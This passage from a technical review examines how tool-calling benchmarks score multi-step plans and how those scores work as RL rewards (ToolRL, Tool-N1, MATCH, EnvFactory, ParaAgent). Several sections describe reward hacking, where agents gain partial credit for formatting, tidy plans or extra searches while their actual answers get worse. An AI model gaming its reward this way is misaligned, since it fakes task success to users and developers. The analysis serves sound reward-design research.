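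Throughout the experiment, exact match counted none of the 869 steps that came after a mistake as right. Noorain and colleagues also looked for recoveries, in which a step that builds on an earlier mistake leads to one that matches the reference again, and found none in 580 opportunities. A model could return to the reference only by producing the right number by chance, with odds of about 1 in 100,000 each time, so the expected number of recoveries was 0.006. A model that corrected itself 20% of the time would therefore have produced the same zeros as one that never did.

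This can mislead researchers who fit statistical models to such data. Severity is the share of its accuracy that a model loses once its history contains a mistake. The scoring rule fixes severity at 1, whatever the model does. When Noorain and colleagues estimated it with a standard statistical method, they got 0.92 and 0.73, and the fit passed all the usual checks. A reader who didn't know about the scoring rule would take those numbers for a real difference between models.

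### Grading a step by the value the model holds

Noorain and colleagues propose fixing this by giving credit for a call that correctly continues from the value the model actually has. In the example, tool A with the input 81,330 would count as right. They regraded their saved outputs this way without rerunning any model. Steps after a correct history had the same average score under both rules, 0.658, as they should.

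Severity dropped from 1 to 0.149 for Llama-3.1-8B (89% interval 0.02 to 0.27) and to 0.316 for ALLaM-2-7B (0.07 to 0.50). Llama was therefore about 15% less likely to make a correct call after a mistake than after a correct history. The rest of its apparent collapse came from comparing its calls with numbers it could not have obtained.

Sinha and colleagues had already used similar scoring in 2025. The models they tested kept a running total over many turns, and a turn counted as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. When the researchers put wrong answers into the history, models that answered without written reasoning, including larger ones, made more mistakes later. But the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Mistakes in the history can therefore lead to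 more mistakes, though perhaps few in current reasoning models.

When a grader judges each step by the value the model holds at that point, a high score no longer means that the task succeeded. Suppose a model reads the wrong radar file at step 0 of the flood plan and then converts and uses the result correctly. It would earn credit for steps 1 and 2, although the user would get the flood depth for a different storm. The grader also has to work out the right continuation for each run, and two models may receive different inputs at the same step, which makes their scores harder to compare. For these reasons, Noorain and colleagues report both scores and keep agreement with the reference as the main one.

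The new estimates rest on only two small models. One of them, ALLaM-2-7B, broke the odd-or-even rule for picking tools more often than random choice would, so its severity of 0.316 comes from a model that wasn't really doing the task. The other three models made too few mistakes to add to the estimates. Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 steps, and GPT-OSS-120B made one fresh error.

Llama-3.3-70B's errors did not appear to accumulate on four-step tasks, but six of its seven errors there were on the last step, so they could not affect later steps. On six-step tasks, it lost 19% of its accuracy, with an interval from 6% to 35%, based on 12 tasks. The inputs were also unusually easy because the model only had to copy a number that had just appeared. The loss could be quite different with harder inputs.

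### How far the claim extends

Noorain and colleagues extend their result to benchmarks that compare calls, or their results, with a fixed reference, but in discussing limitations they leave open whether it holds beyond tasks with hidden constants. The result requires that the grader compare each step with the reference and that a model can't derive the later reference values after making a mistake. Many benchmarks don't meet the second condition.

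DisasterBench is one of them, because its plans contain placeholders instead of results. The right input for step 2 of the flood plan is "`converted_rain` from step 1", even if the model named the wrong radar file at step 0. The later steps can still match the reference exactly, so a step score would show that the model returned to the correct plan. The whole plan still scores 0 on exact match, but only because of the wrong file name.

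In the Berkeley leaderboard's single-turn tests, the argument values come from the user's request, so the model can derive them even if it got something else wrong. The multi-turn tests also check the final state, so an agent can correct an earlier mistake. For example, if it puts a file in the wrong folder and then moves it, the final state can still be right.

*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) grades both the final state and the calls. It searches the entire run for each reference call, in any order, so an agent still gets credit for a correct call made after a wrong one. A separate efficiency score accounts for duplicate calls.

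τ-bench, which Noorain and colleagues list among the benchmarks with a fixed reference, compares the final database with the expected one. An agent that looks up the wrong order can look up the right one next. Kher, DK and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, measured both kinds of score on tasks based on its successor, τ²-bench. Given 128 tools and a correct history, GPT-5.4 picked the reference tool at 57.2% of steps. When it worked from its own history, it completed 58.2% of the turns, judged mainly by the state of the database.

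If every mismatch had made its turn fail and errors were independent, only 19% of three-call turns would have succeeded. Many mismatches must have been harmless or repairable, unless nearly all of them fell in the same turns.

The claim applies to chains like the ones in the experiment, where each value depends on the last and the agent can't go back. To tell whether it applies to another benchmark, a researcher can check whether a model that noticed its mistake could still produce a call that matches the reference.

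Earlier mistakes also cause later failures even when agents can repair them. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of the 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents fixed when they started from correct code.

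The effect varies in strength. In *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that handle video and sound, replacing a model's earlier answers with correct ones could raise its scores, but the improvement was not always clear.

### Smooth progress that looks sudden

The product rule also bears on a debate about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the results of the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing metrics. In plans of ten steps, steady progress on single steps would look like this:

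| Step accuracy | Average number of wrong steps | Exact match with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As models improve, the number of wrong steps falls at a mostly steady rate, while exact match stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small benchmarks exaggerate the effect. With 233 tasks, a model whose true exact match is 0.1% would score exactly 0 about 80% of the time, so it would seem to have no ability.

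Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size, but edit-distance scores for the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models had above-chance accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the model rates the right option highest.

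They also produced artificial jumps in image models' scores by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly. But they acknowledge that errors on successive symbols aren't independent, and they don't claim that every sudden ability is an illusion.

Later work has found jumps that don't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on multiple-choice exams at different points in training. Once the training loss fell below a threshold, accuracy began to improve, and so did the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities). *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) also observed abrupt switches between behaviours when it measured probabilities instead of right and wrong answers.

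The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the emergence score that the 2023 argument partly relied on. Four models of increasing size with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, too low for the ability to count as sudden, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained hundreds of small models, varying only the random starting point within each size, and tested them on additions longer than any in training. At many sizes the models split into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that hadn't. The split remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. As the models got bigger, the share of successful ones mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained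 one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success had changed only a little.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. For tool plans, this can be checked by comparing exact match with the product of the step accuracies after a correct history. If the two rise equally fast, better single steps are enough to explain the jump. If exact match rises much faster, something else has changed, such as how often the model adds unnecessary calls or how well it copes with its own history.

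## Exact match and partial credit as training rewards

Developers also use these scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure uses that score as a reward, making high-scoring attempts more likely. Because training reinforces whatever earns a high score, a loophole that would only mislead readers of a benchmark changes the model itself when the score is used as a reward.

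### How a score becomes a reward

Most of the studies in this section use a method called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, often four or eight, and the program compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

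When every attempt in a group fails, an all-or-nothing reward gives them all the same score, so the model has no differences to learn from. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use visual tools, notes that the same is true when every attempt succeeds. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, four independent attempts all fail 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so most groups of four provide no training signal. Without partial credit, 38% of the training tasks in *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover from tool failures, would have had no variation in reward.

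Partial credit restores the signal, but the model can then earn reward without finishing the task. Raising the reward without getting better at the task is called reward hacking. Making the partial credit small doesn't necessarily prevent it, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A group with rewards of 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 gets the same advantages (1.73 for the first attempt and −0.58 for the others) as a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. *Bench2Robust* limits the reward for unfinished tasks to 0.3, which helps when another attempt in the group succeeds, but the normalisation cancels out the limit when none does.

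### ToolRL and Tool-N1

Two papers from spring 2025 drew opposite conclusions about partial credit. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, add up points for three things:

- **Tool names:** the number of names that appear in both the model's answer and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either.
- **Parameter names:** the same ratio for each reference call, summed over the calls.
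- **Values:** one point for each correct parameter value.

If an answer earns m of M possible points, its reward is

6 × m / M − 3 + f

where f is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. The reward runs from −3 to 4.

Qian and colleagues compared this reward with coarser versions. The coarsest gives credit for correctness only if the whole set of calls matches the reference. These are the overall scores on version 3 of the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL):

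| Model | Before training | Graded reward | Coarsest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.41% | 46.20% | 36.72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.09% | 44.10% | 35.95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.04% | 52.98% | 51.40% |

The graded reward helped least for the model that started out best, as one would expect if its main benefit is to provide a signal when success is rare. Llama got much better at writing calls for synthetic single-turn requests (74% against 52% with the coarsest reward). But the smallest Qwen model barely improved on those requests, and gained most in recognising requests that none of the available functions fits (56% against 12%). Such requests have no correct call to get partly right, so denser credit for calls can't be the whole explanation.

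Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, give a reward of 1 if the format, the tool names and all the arguments are right, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with two kinds of partial credit, using Qwen2.5-7B and BFCL's single-turn tests:

| Reward | Synthetic requests | Real requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 89.25% | 80.38% | 84.82% |
| 0.2 for the right format | 87.83% | 79.64% | 83.74% |
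| 0.2 for the format and 0.2 for function names | 88.54% | 76.61% | 82.58% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to reward hacking, in which the model learns superficial features such as formatting instead of correct calls. The test scores fit this explanation but don't establish it.

The two results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest, because neither paper tested the reward that the other recommends. Tool-N1's partial credit gives no points for parameters, so a call with four of five arguments right earns the same 0.4 as one with none right. ToolRL's graded reward would score those two calls differently. ToolRL's coarsest reward still includes a separate point for format, so it is closer to the second row of the Tool-N1 table than to the first.

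The models also differed before training. The three in the ToolRL comparison got between 16% and 43% of the synthetic single-turn calls right, while Tool-N1's model got at least 74%. A model that often succeeds can learn plenty from an all-or-nothing reward. Tool-N1 also had nearly 70,000 training examples, while ToolRL had 4,000. Both papers split longer tasks into single steps for training, so neither shows which reward works better for whole plans.

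### Both rewards on the same data

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on ToolRL's 4,000 examples with both exact-match and partial-credit rewards. It also tested a curriculum that picks tasks close to the model's current ability plus some harder ones. API-Bank is a benchmark of dialogues that require tool calls.

| Training tasks | Reward | API-Bank | BFCL V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
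| All | All or nothing | 60.47% | 53.91% |
| All | ToolRL | 64.32% | 57.73% |
| All | MATCH | 66.67% | 59.62% |
| Curriculum | All or nothing | 64.82% | 57.38% |
| Curriculum | ToolRL | 65.33% | 60.05% |
| Curriculum | MATCH | 72.19% | 62.87% |

ToolRL's reward beat the all-or-nothing reward by almost 4 points on both benchmarks. With the curriculum, the lead shrank to 0.5 points on API-Bank and 2.7 on BFCL. This suggests that the all-or-nothing reward did worse partly because of tasks on which every attempt had the same result. For a 7B model with little data, this comparison is better evidence than either 2025 paper provides. It doesn't refute Tool-N1's finding, which came from 17 times as many examples and a different form of partial credit.

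Exact matching also outperformed partial credit in *ARC* (2026), a study of training for open-ended interaction. Qwen3-8B averaged 27.9 over five test scores with a reward for exact tool calls and 24.9 with partial credit for them. What the partial credit covers and how often the model already succeeds probably matter more than whether the reward is graded at all.

MATCH's own reward gives 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if all the parameter names are right, and another 0.3 if all the values are right too. A call to the wrong tool scores zero even if its arguments match, but a call with the right tool and parameter names still scores 0.7 when its values are wrong. The misrouted flood plan would get 0.9, and the padded one would get full marks because Liu and colleagues don't penalise extra calls.

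### EnvFactory: adding the calls and the final state

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, combine a comparison of calls with state-based scoring:

R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

R_traj measures how well the model's calls match the reference calls, R_state measures whether the final databases are equivalent, and P_length penalises unnecessarily long sequences of calls. The weights α and γ balance the three terms.

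Combining the two checks helps because comparing calls can reject harmless variations, while comparing final states misses calls that only read data. Xu and colleagues also mark which argument values in the reference don't affect correctness.

They tested five values of α on BFCL V3. Weighting the calls and the final state equally scored highest, at 41.38%, and using only one of them scored lower. The highest score matches the multi-turn result they report for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning without earlier fine-tuning. The model scored 33.50% before any training. These results support using both the calls and the final state, but they don't show whether the length penalty helps, because it was the same in every run.

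On a read-only task like the flood plan, the state term is the same for every attempt that doesn't change the databases. Subtracting the group mean removes it, so only the calls and the length penalty can affect training. Because EnvFactory adds its terms together, an agent can get credit for matching calls even when the final state is wrong.

### What gating changes: a small case

Instead of adding the terms, a reward can give partial credit only if the outcome is good, which is called gating on the outcome. In the flood task, suppose one attempt names all three tools and all three parameters correctly but gets every value wrong, while a shorter attempt makes the first call correctly and stops. The user doesn't learn how deep the water will be from either attempt, so with gating neither gets partial credit.

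ToolRL would score each step separately during training, but its formula also works on a whole plan. The reference plan has three calls with one parameter each, so M = 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. All the attempts have the right format.

| Attempt | Tool names | Parameter names | Values | Ungated reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the right tools, wrong values | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.43 | 0 |
| First call only | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
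| Reference plan | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The gated reward multiplies the ungated one by 1 if the user gets the right depth and by 0 otherwise.

In a group with two attempts of each failing kind, the ungated reward gives the plans with wrong values an advantage of +1 and the short attempts −1. Training therefore favours plans without a single correct call over attempts whose only call was correct. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), a comparison of training methods, uses this formula:

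0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of names right + 0.5 × share of arguments right − 0.1 × number of extra calls

If a wrong value counts as a wrong argument, the two failing attempts get 0.50 and 0.47, a difference of only 0.03, but the advantages are still +1 and −1.

With the gate, all four attempts get 0 and the group has no effect on training. Suppose instead that the group contains the reference plan, one plan with wrong values and two short attempts. Without the gate, the plan with wrong values has a slightly positive advantage (+0.04), so training makes it a little more likely even though another attempt succeeded. With the gate, its advantage is −0.58, the same as for the short attempts.

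Giving partial credit only to plans that succeed stops the reward from pushing the model towards useless plans, but also leaves no training signal when every attempt fails. Partial credit can then only rank successful attempts against each other, for example by giving less to one with an unnecessary call.

### ParaAgent: gating only part of the reward

In ParaAgent, Yue and colleagues gate one of three rewards. Their agent alternates between searching a large library for tools and running those it finds. Before running them, it writes a plan that lists the tools, their dependencies and the call order.

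The step reward is the average of two checks on each step, one for correct formatting and one for whether the agent wrote a valid plan when it needed one. The phase reward covers each stretch of tool calls:

R_phase = g × average of (0.1 + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × O + 0.5 × E)

The 0.1 is for listing only tools that the search retrieved, and a phase that lists any other tool gets 0. D is 1 if the declared dependencies agree with a graph of known dependencies between tools, and O is 1 if the planned order respects that graph. E is the share of scheduled tools that ran successfully once their inputs were ready. The gate g depends on the final answer.

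The trajectory reward is

R_traj = 0.1 × share of needed tools found + 0.4 × share of needed tools called successfully + R_ans

A language model scores the answer. The score, R_ans, is 1.5 if the answer is complete, faithful to the tool results and backed by enough evidence. Weaker answers get 0.5, 0 or −0.5. The gate is R_ans clipped to between 0 and 1, so an answer that scores 0.5 gets half the phase credit and one that scores 0 or less gets none.

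The phase reward needs a gate because the agent writes the plan it is graded against. An agent on the flood task could plan only the rain forecast, run it perfectly and earn full phase credit without predicting the water depth.

Yue and colleagues trained versions of the 4B model with parts of the reward removed:

| Version | ToolBench success | API-Bank success |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.66% | 24.00% |
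| No gate | 40.56% | 20.00% |
| No phase reward | 44.56% | 18.00% |
| No step reward | 44.21% | 14.00% |

On ToolBench, which has 765 test tasks, removing the gate lowered the score more than removing the phase reward. Ungated credit for tidy plans may therefore be worse than no credit for plans. The 9-point loss without the gate is probably too large to be due to the choice of tasks, but the 4-point difference between the second and third rows could be chance. The API-Bank test has only 50 tasks, so each one counts for 2 points and the order of the lower rows means little.

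In the trajectory reward, an agent that finds and successfully calls every needed tool earns 0.5 from the tool terms even if its answer is worthless, so there is still some training signal when answers fail. These terms match tools by name, so wrong parameters don't lower the tool score as long as the call runs.

How the rewards are combined also matters. ParaAgent normalises the three rewards separately within each group, then weights the trajectory, phase and step advantages 4:2:1. When Yue and colleagues summed the rewards before normalising them, the agent covered more of the needed tools on ToolBench (46.5%, up from 42.5%) but completed slightly fewer tasks (47.0%, down from 49.7%).

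### When the gate stays shut

Gates also appear in simpler rewards. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for training search agents, multiplies the reward for the answer by a bonus of 0.005 per tool call, up to 0.15. The agent earns no bonus if its answer is wrong, but it still has a reason to make unnecessary searches on questions it can answer, because a right answer earns more after 30 calls than after five.

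*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports an agent that could raise its reward for good behaviour while its answers got worse. Gating that reward on correctness stopped this. The gate worked because it used F1, which gave many partly right answers some credit. On tasks where F1 is almost always 0, the gate would block nearly all the credit. For such tasks, the guide recommends fine-tuning the model on examples first, adding partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. ParaAgent takes the first approach, fine-tuning on 10,906 example trajectories before reinforcement learning.

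Developers can also phase out partial credit during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with extra reward for good intermediate behaviour, such as inspecting the footage. With a fixed weight, this reward kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished edit fell. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline. The resulting agent averaged 0.568 across three types of task, against 0.559 for an agent trained only on outcomes, so the temporary credit did little harm but brought no clear gain in finished work.
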